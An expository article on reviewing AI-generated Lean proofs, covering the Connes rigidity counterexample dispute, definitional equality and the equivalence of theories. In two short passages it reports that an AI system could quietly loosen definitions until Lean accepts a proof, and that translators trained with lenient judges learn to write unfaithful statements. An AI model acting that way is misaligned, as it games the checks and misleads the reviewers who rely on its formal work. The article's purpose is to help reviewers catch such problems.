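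The release's metadata gives its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when a group of mathematicians published a human-checked version of another OpenAI result on the day it was announced, and the result was quickly accepted. They blame the lack of such readers for the dispute over one of the August results. This can't be the whole explanation, since all ten August results had the same review status and Kallel and El Louadi describe a dispute over only one.

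### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Every group gives rise to an algebra of operators called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that this never happens to a countable group that has property (T) and is ICC, short for "infinite conjugacy classes". A group is ICC if, for every element x other than the identity, there are infinitely many different elements of the form gxg⁻¹, where g is in the group. Refuting the conjecture requires two different groups with both properties and the same algebra.

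Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains OpenAI's idea in ordinary mathematics. It relies on the fact that different groups can have the same algebra. A small example is the numbers 0 to 3, added as on a clock with four hours, and pairs of bits, added without carrying. The groups differ because it takes four 1s to get back to 0 on the clock, while any pair of bits added to itself gives zero. They have the same algebra because the algebra of a finite commutative group depends only on its number of elements, and both have four. OpenAI used infinite commutative groups that differ in a similar way and combined each with the same second group, which acts on it. The hard part is making sure the combined groups have property (T), are ICC and still share an algebra.

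#### What the critic claimed

Within a day of the release, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups are not ICC. On September 13, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted the critique's abstract and linked to version 17. The critic claimed to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, found "two independent paths to failure" and formalised both in Lean without placeholders. The critic concluded in the abstract that the conjecture remains open.

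Kallel and El Louadi recount that by then a mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique and commentators had found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some people following the argument asked language models which side was right.

#### What Lean could settle

Kallel and El Louadi say the open question is whether the lemmas used to establish ICC apply to the groups that OpenAI actually constructed. They take no side on the mathematics, but they conclude that nobody can answer this question by reading the statement alone.

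If the kernel is sound and the short definition of ICC is right, the groups in the code are ICC. The formal statement reportedly includes ICC as an explicit condition and defines it in the standard way: the group is infinite, and so is every conjugacy class except that of the identity. A Lean proof can apply a lemma to a group only if it also proves that the group meets the lemma's hypotheses, and the kernel checks this. The groups don't have to be the ones OpenAI had in mind, because any groups that meet all the conditions refute the conjecture.

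The critic's own Lean files don't change this. If they really proved that the same groups, under the same definition, are not ICC, anyone could combine the two proofs into a proof of `False`, which would mean Lean has a bug. The critic's files are far more likely to be about different groups or a different condition. To find out, a reviewer can ask the critic for a theorem stated in terms of the original project's own definitions.

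Lean could not check whether the other local definitions are right. The file has 22, including the definitions of property (T), the algebra, the trace (a function that assigns a number to each operator in the algebra) and what it means for two algebras to be the same. As of August 28, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly said what the 223 lines mean.

#### Where the matter stands

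Connes's conjecture is false, and the evidence for this no longer depends on OpenAI's definitions. Zhou used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to help construct a different pair of groups with the required properties. The construction keeps the commutative group fixed and changes how the second group acts on it. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Kallel and El Louadi count at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples.

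OpenAI's theorem is stronger than Zhou's because it gives an infinite family of different groups that all share one algebra. According to MathWorld, this also answers Sorin Popa's 2013 question of whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can have the same algebra. A single pair of groups can't answer that question. Anyone who cites the stronger result still relies on OpenAI's proof and, for the Lean version, on its 22 definitions.

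### What the human audit covered

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, September 2026) collects 18 reports on the ten August results. Every result has at least one report. The Connes result has only one, whose reviewer found the construction sound and asked mainly for changes in notation. No confirmed error in a main result remains across the 18 reports.

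The audit does not reconstruct the ten proofs, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim that it does. For the sphere-packing result, a reviewer independently recalculated the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. For a result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the volume of certain convex bodies, the reviewer in one of the two reports asks for major revision because several steps are too compressed to check, but doesn't claim that any of them is wrong.

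One objection was a reading error. The reviewer had worked from text extracted from the PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol in OpenAI's formula, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible only for the altered formula. A reviewer who works from a Lean file avoids this problem because Lean reads the same plain text that the reviewer sees.

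Later work supports some results more directly than the reports do. One of OpenAI's August results concerns the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the grid point nearest to a given point. It shows that even an answer within a factor of n^(1/400) is hard to compute. A later paper by Song raises the factor to almost n^(1/8), which implies OpenAI's result if both define the problem and "hard" in the same way. In OpenAI's Lean file, those two notions depend on 40 local definitions.

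Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they ran the review project and wrote part of what they assess. Their standards also count an AI-generated analysis as "human" if a person has checked it and takes responsibility for it. Some of the reports compare the written theorems with the formal ones, but the audit describes no systematic check of the 218 definitions, so it is mainly evidence about the manuscripts.

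### From no local definitions to 10,000 lines

The amount of reading has little to do with how hard a theorem is to prove:

| Statement | What a reviewer finds between it and Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 local definitions |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 local definitions |
| Closest vector problem | 40 local definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of relevant code |
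| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |

The Riemann hypothesis took 17 million lines to prove, but its statement needs nothing beyond Mathlib.

The figures for the last two rows come from Buzzard's Xena Project post. The classification of finite simple groups shows how much reading the dependency computation can save. Axiom's statement of the theorem is five lines long and is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write under human direction. Its file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. Only about 5,600 of those lines, or 2%, contain the relevant definitions. Many of these describe the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Most of them are not in Mathlib yet.

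The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is about shapes defined by polynomial equations and which of their features come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside them. Somebody has proposed a Lean statement of it for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. It needs 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib lacks, among other things, the cycle class map, which links the smaller shapes to the features. Those lines may include lemmas and proofs that a reviewer could skip, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 5,600.

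People who set problems can keep the reading short by choosing ones that need few new definitions. The AI formalization leaderboard run by Lean's developers looks for hard problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup. That works for a benchmark, but mathematicians can't choose their theorems by how many of the definitions are already in a library.

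### When a proof is evidence for the definitions

Buzzard trusts the definitions behind the classification mainly because Axiom's system proved the theorem, which would be false if a group were missing from the list. The most likely mistake in defining a sporadic group, such as one wrong matrix entry, would normally produce a different group, leaving the real one off the list. A successful proof therefore rules out such mistakes across all 5,600 lines at once.

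But if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, included every group with the same number of elements, the theorem would still be true. So a reviewer who has one day for those 5,600 lines should look for definitions that are too broad and rely on the proof to check the matrices.

For a counterexample like OpenAI's, the same reasoning gives very little assurance that the definitions are right. The theorem claims that groups with certain properties exist, and looser definitions of those properties make such groups easier to find. If the local definition of property (T) had mistakenly admitted every group, the theorem would have followed from Connes's 1976 result that a large class of ICC groups all have the same algebra. The proof would have been easier, and nothing in Lean would have looked wrong. Definitions that were too strict would have made the proof harder, but the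 result would still hold, since groups that meet a stricter condition also meet the intended one. A successful proof therefore offers almost no protection against definitions that are too loose, so somebody has to read them.

The evidence also depends on who could change the definitions, and when. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system could easily change the meaning of what it translates to get Lean to accept a proof. If a system keeps adjusting definitions until it can prove a theorem, some of the changes will be real corrections, because a failed proof often reveals a mistake. Others may only make the theorem easier, and the finished project looks the same either way. The proof is much better evidence if someone settled the definitions before work on it began, as Ilin and Nugent did when they wrote the statement of Grothendieck's theorem themselves.

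There is no such evidence for the Hodge conjecture, because nobody has proved it. If an AI system suddenly proved or refuted the Lean version, a reviewer would first suspect a mistake in the 10,000 lines. People who maintain collections of open problems do find errors in the problem statements this way. Without a proof or refutation, a reviewer can only read the definitions, or test them by proving smaller theorems known to be true of the real objects.

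## Equality, library design and the equivalence of theories

The definitions behind a theorem sometimes differ from the textbook's without being wrong. There are several constructions of the real numbers, and as Buzzard (2024) remarks in *Grothendieck's Use of Equality*, no mathematician would say which one they use. In a proof assistant, though, two constructions of the same thing are different objects, and a theorem about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. To judge whether two definitions or theories amount to the same thing, a reviewer has to know which kind of sameness the author has proved.

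### Definitional equality, propositional equality and isomorphism

Two expressions in Lean are definitionally equal if the kernel can confirm that they are the same by unfolding definitions and computing. This is how `rfl` proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Two expressions are propositionally equal if there is a proof that they are equal. Every definitional equality is also a propositional one, but many true equations can't be proved by computation alone.

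Which equations need an argument can depend on how a library sets up its definitions. Lean's library defines addition of natural numbers with two rules that look at the second number:

```
n + 0       = n
n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1
```

The kernel can reduce n + 0 to n in one step, even when n is a variable. It can't reduce 0 + n unless n is given as 0 or a successor, so proving 0 + n = n requires induction. The equation holds for n = 0 by the first reduction, and if it holds for n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1.

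```
example (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl                -- accepted
example (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := rfl                -- rejected
example (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := Nat.zero_add n     -- accepted
```

Rocq's library instead defines addition by recursion on the first number, so 0 + n = n holds by computation and n + 0 = n needs induction. Both libraries contain proofs of both equations, so neither definition is wrong.

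The difference becomes more visible when a type depends on n. In Lean, `Vector ℕ n` is the type of lists of exactly n natural numbers, and joining lists of lengths a and b gives a list of length a + b. Suppose an author wants to state that joining an empty list e to a list v changes nothing:

```
example (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ n) (e : Vector ℕ 0) : v ++ e = v   -- can be stated
example (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ n) (e : Vector ℕ 0) : e ++ v = v   -- type error
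```

In the last line, the left side has length 0 + n and the right side has length n. These lengths are propositionally equal but not definitionally equal, so the two sides have different types and Lean rejects the equation before any proof is attempted. The author has to insert a cast, which uses the theorem 0 + n = n to give v the other type: `e ++ v = v.cast (Nat.zero_add n).symm`. In Rocq, the same problem occurs when the lists are joined in the other order. Casts make a statement ugly, but this one doesn't change the entries of the list. A reviewer only needs to check that the equation behind a cast is a theorem and not an extra hypothesis.

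For most purposes mathematicians want something looser than either kind of equality. McAllester (2021), in *Dependent Type Theory as Related to the Bourbaki Notions of Structure and Isomorphism*, returns to a 1939 definition by the group of mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki. A structure is a set, the carrier, with some operations or relations on it. An isomorphism is a bijection (a one-to-one correspondence) between two carriers that maps the structure on one to the structure on the other.

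A bijection without that last condition proves only that the carriers have the same size. The two four-element groups that helped to explain the Connes counterexample, the numbers 0 to 3 on a clock and the pairs of bits, make a good test case:

```
example : Nonempty (ZMod 4 ≃ ZMod 2 × ZMod 2)        -- true
example : ¬ Nonempty (ZMod 4 ≃+ ZMod 2 × ZMod 2)     -- also true
```

The symbol `≃` stands for a bijection, and `≃+` for a bijection that respects addition. Any bijection can transfer the clock's addition to the pairs of bits. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 00, 01, 10 and 11, then 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 01 + 01 = 10. But the pairs of bits already had an addition without carrying, in which 01 + 01 = 00, and no choice of bijection makes the transferred addition agree with it.

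Mathlib also has `≃+*` for ring isomorphisms and `≃o` for order isomorphisms. If an author says that two rings are "equivalent" but the Lean theorem uses a plain `≃`, the theorem shows only that the rings have the same cardinality.

### When two theories are equivalent

The same question arises for whole theories. A theory consists of axioms and a vocabulary, which is a list of symbols for operations and relations. Its models are the structures that satisfy the axioms, so the models of group theory are groups. Two theories can be equivalent even if their vocabularies differ, and logicians have several definitions of equivalence.

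Definitional equivalence is the strictest of these. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, define it through a common extension: you add to each theory explicit definitions of the other theory's symbols, and the two enlarged theories must then have the same theorems. For example, one theory of linear orders uses <, and another uses ≤. The definitions are:

- x ≤ y means "x < y or x = y".
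- x < y means "x ≤ y and x ≠ y".

If you translate x < y into ≤ and then translate the result back, you get "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y", which simplifies to "x < y and x ≠ y". This is equivalent to x < y only because of the strict order axiom that nothing is less than itself. If an author had left out that axiom, the result would not be equivalent to x < y.

Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability Implies Synonymy*, give an equivalent definition of synonymy. Two theories are synonymous if there are translations in both directions, and translating there and back gives exactly the original relations on the original objects. Bi-interpretability also allows the round trip to end in a copy made of different objects, as long as the theory can define an isomorphism between the copy and the original in its own vocabulary.

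Bi-interpretability is only slightly weaker than definitional equivalence. Friedman and Visser prove that the two coincide for theories that can code finite sequences of their own objects, as arithmetic and set theory can, provided both translations turn single objects into single objects and equality into equality. They also give two weak set theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. One has only sets, and different sets may have the same members. The other has objects and classes, and classes with the same members are equal.

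Their proof builds a model of the first theory with a symmetry σ that swaps elements in pairs and leaves only finitely many in place. If the theories were definitionally equivalent, the same elements would also form a model of the second theory, with the same symmetry. But σ swaps the two members of each class {p, σ(p)} and so leaves the class itself in place. There are infinitely many such classes, so σ would leave infinitely many elements in place, a contradiction.

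*Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart* (2025) gives a more natural pair of theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent, but still treats bi-interpretability as compelling evidence of equivalence for most mathematical purposes. According to *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories* (2020), every bi-interpretation between models of ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, can be turned into a definitional equivalence.

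Morita equivalence also lets the theories have different sorts, separate kinds of object with their own variables. One can formulate Euclidean geometry with points only, with lines only, or with both. These versions can't be definitionally equivalent, because an explicit definition can introduce a new relation but not a new sort. Barrett and Halvorson therefore allow four ways of defining a new sort from old ones: as pairs, as a disjoint union, as the objects with some property, or as a quotient, in which certain objects count as the same. Bi-interpretable theories are Morita equivalent too, since one can always build the copy in a bi-interpretation in these ways.

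The name "Morita equivalence" is ambiguous, because Peter Johnstone had already used it for a notion from topos theory, a branch of category theory. *A Syntactic Characterization of Morita Equivalence* (2015) compares the two notions. They coincide for a restricted kind of logic called coherent logic, but for full first-order logic they match only after one rewrites the theories.

Categorical equivalence ignores vocabulary and requires only that the models of one theory, with the structure-preserving maps between them, form the same pattern as the models and maps of the other. Barrett and Halvorson consider this too liberal, and a small example shows why. Take an infinite list of switches s₀, s₁, s₂, …, each on or off. One theory has no axioms about them. The other has axioms requiring all the other switches to be on if s₀ is on. A model is a setting of all the switches, and there are no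 maps between different settings. Both theories have as many models as there are real numbers, so one can pair the models of one with those of the other, and the theories are categorically equivalent.

Yet no translation connects the two theories. In the theory with axioms, the sentence "s₀ is on" determines the state of every switch, but no consistent sentence does so in the theory without axioms, because a sentence can mention only finitely many switches. The pairing is again only a bijection, this time between models instead of elements.

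Andréka, Madarász and Németi (2022), in *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups*, prove that two theories are definitionally equivalent exactly when there is a bijection between their models that preserves isomorphisms and ultraproducts. An ultraproduct is a standard way of combining infinitely many models into one. They credit Barrett and Halvorson with showing that Morita equivalence is strictly weaker than definitional equivalence, and that categorical equivalence is strictly weaker than Morita equivalence.

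Finally, mutual interpretability requires translations in both directions but puts no condition on the round trips. ZF and ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, are mutually interpretable. ZFC interprets ZF trivially. ZF interprets ZFC because, as Gödel showed, the constructible sets in any universe of ZF form a universe where choice holds. But a round trip that starts in a universe where choice fails ends in one where it holds. An author who has only a pair of translations should therefore claim only that if one theory is consistent, so is the other.

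### Boolean algebras and Boolean rings

A Boolean algebra generalises the subsets of a set. It has operations ⊓ (intersection), ⊔ (union) and ᶜ (complement), and constants ⊥ (the empty set) and ⊤ (the whole set), with the usual laws. A Boolean ring is a ring with a 1, so it has +, ·, 0 and 1, and it satisfies one extra law, a·a = a. The translations are:

| Ring symbol, defined in a Boolean algebra | Algebra symbol, defined in a Boolean ring |
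|---|---|
| a + b means (a ⊓ bᶜ) ⊔ (b ⊓ aᶜ) | a ⊔ b means a + b + ab |
| ab means a ⊓ b | a ⊓ b means ab |
| −a means a | aᶜ means 1 + a |
| 0 means ⊥, and 1 means ⊤ | ⊥ means 0, and ⊤ means 1 |

For subsets, a + b contains the elements that are in exactly one of a and b. If a = {1, 2} and b = {2, 3}, then a + b = {1, 3} and ab = {2}, so a + b + ab = {1, 2, 3}, which is the union of a and b.

An author first has to prove that the translated symbols obey the right axioms. In a Boolean ring this depends on two facts that aren't among the axioms. The first is a + a = 0. Squaring a + a gives four copies of a, but by the extra law it also gives a + a back, so two of the copies must cancel. The other is ab = ba. Squaring a + b gives a + ab + ba + b, which must equal a + b, so ab + ba = 0, and adding ba to both sides gives ab = ba. The laws of a Boolean algebra are then short calculations:

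- a ⊔ aᶜ = a + (1 + a) + a(1 + a) = 1 + (a + a) + (a + a) = 1
- a ⊓ aᶜ = a(1 + a) = a + a = 0
- a ⊓ (b ⊔ c) = ab + ac + abc = (a ⊓ b) ⊔ (a ⊓ c)

In the other direction, the extra law follows immediately from a ⊓ a = a. The most tedious ring law to check is (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), which holds because both sides contain whatever is in an odd number of a, b and c.

These checks show only that each theory interprets the other. The round trips still remain. Start with a ring, turn it into an algebra, and use the algebra to define a new sum. The two parts of the new sum are a(1 + b) = a + ab and b(1 + a) = b + ab. Their product is four copies of ab, which is 0, so their union is simply their sum:

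(a + ab) + (b + ab) = a + b

The new sum is the old one, and multiplication and the constants never changed.

The other round trip starts with a Boolean algebra, turns it into a ring, and turns that ring back into an algebra. The new union is a + b + ab. For subsets, a + b contains what is in exactly one of the two and ab contains what is in both. These don't overlap, so adding them gives a ⊔ b. The new complement is 1 + a = (⊤ ⊓ aᶜ) ⊔ (a ⊓ ⊤ᶜ) = aᶜ ⊔ ⊥ = aᶜ. Both round trips return exactly the original operations on the original elements, so the two theories are definitionally equivalent.

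Mathlib records this with two type synonyms. If α is a Boolean ring, `AsBoolAlg α` has the same elements but comes with the operations of a Boolean algebra, and `AsBoolRing` does the reverse. The round trips are isomorphisms:

```
AsBoolRing (AsBoolAlg α) ≃+* α     -- if α is a Boolean ring
AsBoolAlg (AsBoolRing α) ≃o α      -- if α is a Boolean algebra
```

For the algebra, an isomorphism of orders is enough because the order determines the operations. Mathlib also has a bijection from α to `AsBoolAlg α`, but it exists for any type α because the elements are the same. The mathematical content is in the accompanying lemmas, for example that a ⊔ b corresponds to a + b + ab. Mathlib also defines an equivalence between the category of Boolean rings and the category of Boolean algebras, but taken alone, the claim that these categories are equivalent is the weakest of these claims.

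The synonyms prevent a clash of notation. For sets of numbers, Mathlib can use A + B for the set of all sums x + y, so {1, 2} + {2, 3} is {3, 4, 5}. If every Boolean algebra automatically became a ring, the same expression could also mean {1, 3}.

### Numbers and finite sets

Arithmetic and finite set theory are a harder case because their equivalence depends on one axiom that is easy to leave out. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Finite set theory is ZF with the axiom of infinity replaced by its negation.

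Wilhelm Ackermann defined sets within arithmetic by treating each number as a set. A number m is a member of n if the binary digit of n in position m is 1, counting positions from 0 at the right. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, with 1s in positions 0, 1 and 3, so it codes the set {0, 1, 3}. John von Neumann defined numbers within set theory by taking each number to be the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is ∅, 1 is {∅} and 2 is {∅, {∅}}.

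If you start with the natural numbers, build Ackermann's sets and look for von Neumann's numbers among them, you get a copy of the natural numbers rather than the originals. The sets for 0, 1 and 2 have the codes 0, 1 and 3, so the set for 3 has the code 2⁰ + 2¹ + 2³ = 11, and the set for 4 has the code 2,059. Arithmetic can define the function that takes each number to the code of its set.

The axiom matters for the round trip that starts from sets. To give a set a code, one first codes all its members and then adds up the corresponding powers of 2. This works only if the recursion from a set to its members, to their members and so on is justified. One way to justify it is ∈-induction, the principle that if a property holds for a set whenever it holds for all of the set's members, then it holds for every set.

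In ordinary set theory ∈-induction is a theorem, but the usual proof requires every set a to have a transitive closure, a set that contains a's members, their members and so on. Suppose a property holds of a set whenever it holds of all the set's members, but a lacks it. Collect all the sets that lack the property from among a and the sets in its transitive closure. By the axiom of foundation, some set in this collection has no members in the collection. All its members then have the property, so it has the property too, which is a contradiction.

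The usual construction of a transitive closure relies on the axiom of infinity, which finite set theory denies. The remaining axioms allow a universe with an endless chain in which x₀ contains x₁, x₁ contains x₂ and so on. Foundation rules out such a chain only if its members form a set. In this universe, x₀ has no transitive closure. But every set that comes from a number by Ackermann's method does have one, so translating the universe into arithmetic and back produces a universe that isn't isomorphic to the original.

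Adding an axiom that every set has a transitive closure, or equivalently ∈-induction, fixes this. Friedman and Visser credit Richard Kaye and Tin Lok Wong with a careful proof in 2007 that finite set theory with the transitive closure axiom is definitionally equivalent to Peano arithmetic. The equivalence also follows from Friedman and Visser's own theorem, because Ackermann's and von Neumann's translations form a bi-interpretation and both preserve equality. Without the added axiom, these translations show only mutual interpretability. A reviewer checking an AI-written proof that arithmetic is equivalent to finite set theory should look for this axiom first.

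### What a library adds to a theory

A structure in a library usually contains more than its textbook definition. Mathlib's `BooleanAlgebra` also stores a difference operation, an implication operation and an order, although ⊓, ⊔ and ᶜ determine all three. These extra fields are harmless because each has an axiom that fixes its value. Adding them produces what Barrett and Halvorson call a definitional extension of the original theory, and every model of the original theory expands to a model of the extension in exactly one way.

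If a local definition omitted the axiom for the difference operation, the field for that operation could hold any function. There would then be 16 two-element Boolean algebras, no two of them isomorphic, because there are 16 ways to assign one of two values to each of the four pairs of elements. The theorem that there is only one two-element Boolean algebra up to isomorphism would be false. For every stored field, a reviewer should find either the axiom that fixes it or a reason why it should be free.

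Libraries store such fields to avoid a problem with definitional equality. To interpret an operation on a type, Lean looks for an instance, a structure that the library has registered for that type, and it may find one by two routes. For a natural number n and an integer x, "n times x" can mean repeated addition, from the additive structure of the integers, or integer multiplication after n is converted to an integer. Induction proves that the results are equal, but they aren't definitionally equal if each route has its own definition. A lemma that uses one route may then fail to apply to a goal that uses the other, even though both look the same on the screen.

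Mathlib avoids this by making "n times x" a field of every additive structure, with axioms requiring it to equal repeated addition. For the integers, the library sets this field to ordinary multiplication, so both ways of obtaining the operation give the same definition. For a similar reason, a metric space in Mathlib stores its topology alongside its distance function, with a proof that the two match.

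Two routes that are propositionally equal can make a proof harder but can't change what a theorem means, whereas routes that lead to different operations can change its meaning, as when a type has two unrelated additions. To tell which case applies, a reviewer can write down both instances and try to prove them equal in Lean with `rfl`. If that fails, someone has to try to prove the equality another way. If the instances are not equal, the reviewer has to find out which one the theorem uses.

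Mathlib's theory of fields also includes the convention that 1/0 = 0, through an additional axiom, 0⁻¹ = 0. The theory needs some axiom of this kind to be equivalent to the textbook theory. Otherwise, there would be a different version of the rational numbers for every possible value of 0⁻¹. The axiom makes it possible to define the inverse explicitly in the textbook's vocabulary: y = x⁻¹ means that xy = 1, or that x and y are both 0.

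A library with 0⁻¹ = 1 would be just as good by this standard, but some of its theorems would be different. In Mathlib, (a⁻¹)⁻¹ = a holds for every a, including 0. With the other convention, (0⁻¹)⁻¹ would be 1, so the theorem would need the hypothesis that a isn't 0. Copying a formula from one library to the other without translating it can turn a true statement into a false one.

### Constructions and characteristic properties

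Library designers also have to decide whether to state a theorem for one particular construction or for everything with a certain property. Buzzard learned how much this matters while formalising schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. The difficulty was with localisation, which adds inverses to a ring. Adding an inverse of 6 to the integers gives the same fractions as adding an inverse of 2 and then an inverse of 3. But in the usual construction, the first ring represents 5/6 by the pair (5, 6), and the second represents it by the pair (5/2, 3).

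In 2018 Chris Hughes proved a lemma in Lean about rings formed by adding one inverse. Buzzard wanted to apply it to rings formed by adding two inverses in turn, but couldn't. Each of these rings is isomorphic to one formed by adding a single inverse, and on paper mathematicians call the two "canonically isomorphic" and write an equals sign between them. Alexander Grothendieck did this throughout his foundational work on algebraic geometry, without ever defining "canonical". To connect the two constructions in Lean, Buzzard had to prove a series of tedious lemmas that were of no use elsewhere.

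The lasting solution was to restate the lemma for any ring that behaves like the localisation. Neil Strickland suggested a suitable property. A ring A, with a map f from R to A, is a localisation of R at a set S if:

- f(s) has an inverse for every s in S;
- every element of A is a fraction f(r)/f(s), with r in R and s in S;
- f(r) = 0 exactly when rs = 0 for some s in S.

Textbooks usually characterise a localisation by its maps to all other rings. This property also determines the ring up to a unique isomorphism, but it is awkward to use. Proving the last of Strickland's conditions from it requires a suitable ring to map to, and the textbook proof uses the explicit construction. Strickland's version mentions only R, S and A, so it avoids the question of which universe the other rings belong to.

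A reviewer should prefer theorems stated for anything with the characteristic property, because they apply to whichever construction a later author uses. But these theorems would be vacuous if nothing had the property, so the library must also contain at least one construction that has it.

*Analyzing Individual Proofs as the Basis of Interoperability between Proof Systems* (Dowek, 2017) recommends the same approach for moving proofs between proof assistants. Different systems justify induction on the natural numbers in different ways, so a portable library should assume only the natural numbers, induction, and a way to define functions by induction. A library of about 340 lemmas, including Fermat's little theorem, was moved this way from Matita to Rocq, HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle.

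### Carrying theorems across

Sometimes a theorem has been proved for one construction but is needed for another. Rocq's library, for example, has unary natural numbers, which are convenient for proofs by induction, and binary ones, which are much faster to compute with. Someone who has proved a theorem about the unary numbers may want it for the binary ones too.

One way to move a theorem from one representation to another is explicit transport. Zimmermann and Herbelin (2015), in *Automatic and Transparent Transfer of Theorems along Isomorphisms*, illustrate this with the theorem that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. Transporting it from unary to binary numbers requires functions that convert in both directions, a proof that converting a binary number to unary and back returns the same number, and proofs that both conversions preserve ≤. Given binary numbers with x ≤ y and y ≤ z, the new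 proof converts them to unary, applies the known theorem, and converts the conclusion back.

Their plugin for Rocq assembles this argument automatically. The kernel checks the resulting proof like any other, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the plugin. The 2015 version handles only statements made from relations, implications and "for all".

Univalence is a more radical approach. It is a principle of homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which two things can be equal in more than one way. *Grothendieck's Equality vs Voevodsky's Equality* (Eckl, 2026) explains it as a correspondence between the proofs that two types are equal and the equivalences between them. For types that behave like ordinary sets, these equivalences are bijections. Under univalence, anything provable about one type carries over to any equivalent type, without a separate lemma for each relation.

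Eckl warns against expecting too much from univalence. The unary and binary numbers are equal as sets in many ways, one for each bijection. Using fast binary arithmetic in a theorem about unary numbers requires the equality that preserves addition and multiplication. Finding it means proving that a conversion function preserves both operations, which is the work that univalence seemed to make unnecessary.

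Ordinary Lean can't consistently assume univalence. In Lean, any two proofs of the same statement are equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. The type `Bool` has two elements, `true` and `false`, and two bijections with itself, one that fixes both elements and one that swaps them. Under univalence, each bijection gives a proof that `Bool = Bool`. Transporting `true` along the first proof gives `true`, and along the second gives `false`. By proof irrelevance the two proofs are equal, so `true = false`, a contradiction. If the axiom list of an ordinary Lean theorem includes univalence, the proof therefore doesn't establish that the theorem is true.

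Lean lacks univalence, so equality between types has little meaning in it. For example, Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute that ℕ = ℤ. A statement that equates two types almost certainly needs an isomorphism instead.

Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi (2023), in *Trocq*, try to keep the automation while avoiding the univalence axiom where possible. They found that existing tools of this kind used univalence even for results with elementary proofs, such as induction for binary numbers. Their Rocq plugin, Trocq, grades the connection between two types by giving each direction one of six levels, from no information to everything an equivalence provides. The plugin works out the lowest levels a given statement requires. Induction for binary numbers requires less than a full equivalence and does not require univalence.

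Trocq also works for types that aren't equivalent. To prove a fact about the remainders of integers modulo p, it is enough to have a map from the integers to the remainders and a way to pick an integer for each remainder. Some statements about types themselves still require univalence, which a reviewer can look for in Rocq's list of assumptions.

| Method | What the author supplies | What a reviewer must additionally trust |
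|---|---|---|
| Explicit transport | Conversions, proofs of the round trips, a lemma for each relation | Nothing |
| Trocq | A relation between the types, a lemma for each symbol | Usually nothing; univalence for some statements |
| Univalence as an axiom | An equivalence that preserves the structure | The axiom, in a system compatible with it |
| Cubical type theory | An equivalence that preserves the structure | A different logic and its kernel |

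Cubical type theory, in the last row, is a newer foundation in which univalence is a theorem. Univalence no longer appears in the list of axioms, but only because the kernel enforces different rules.

### What an equivalence claim must display

An author who claims that two formal theories are equivalent should put four things where a reviewer can read them:

1. **The vocabularies.** These include stored fields and default values, along with the symbols that a textbook would list.
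2. **The translations, in both directions.** They should be explicit definitions, like a ⊔ b = a + b + ab. A proof that some translation exists leaves the reviewer nothing to inspect.
3. **The equality at the end of each round trip.** It may be identity, a definable isomorphism or only an equivalence of categories, and the word "equivalent" could mean any of these.
4. **The axioms.** The reviewer needs those of both theories, to spot a missing one like ∈-induction, and also the axioms that the proof of equivalence itself depends on.

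The long and short proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which use different versions of Mathlib, would be a good candidate. Somebody could copy both versions' definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function into one project under different names, define a map between the two copies of the complex numbers, and prove that it is an isomorphism that carries one zeta function to the other. A proof of the hypothesis for one version would then give a proof for the other.

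## Testing whether two formal statements say the same thing

Often someone has already written a trusted formal statement of a theorem, the reference. An AI system then translates the same theorem from a textbook, and a program has to decide whether this translation, the candidate, agrees with the reference. Comparator can't do this because it requires identical statements, and correct formalisations of one theorem can differ in variable names, the order of hypotheses or the library definitions they use.

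Developers also use programs like this to decide which translations to reward in training. A translator trained with a judge that accepts unfaithful statements learns to write them, as Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out in *SemantEq* (2026).

### Two tests that fail

Definitional equality, which the kernel can check by itself, is too strict a test. It treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but x + y = z and y + x = z as different statements.

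The other is logical equivalence: prove the candidate from the reference, and the reference from the candidate. This accepts far too much:

```
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

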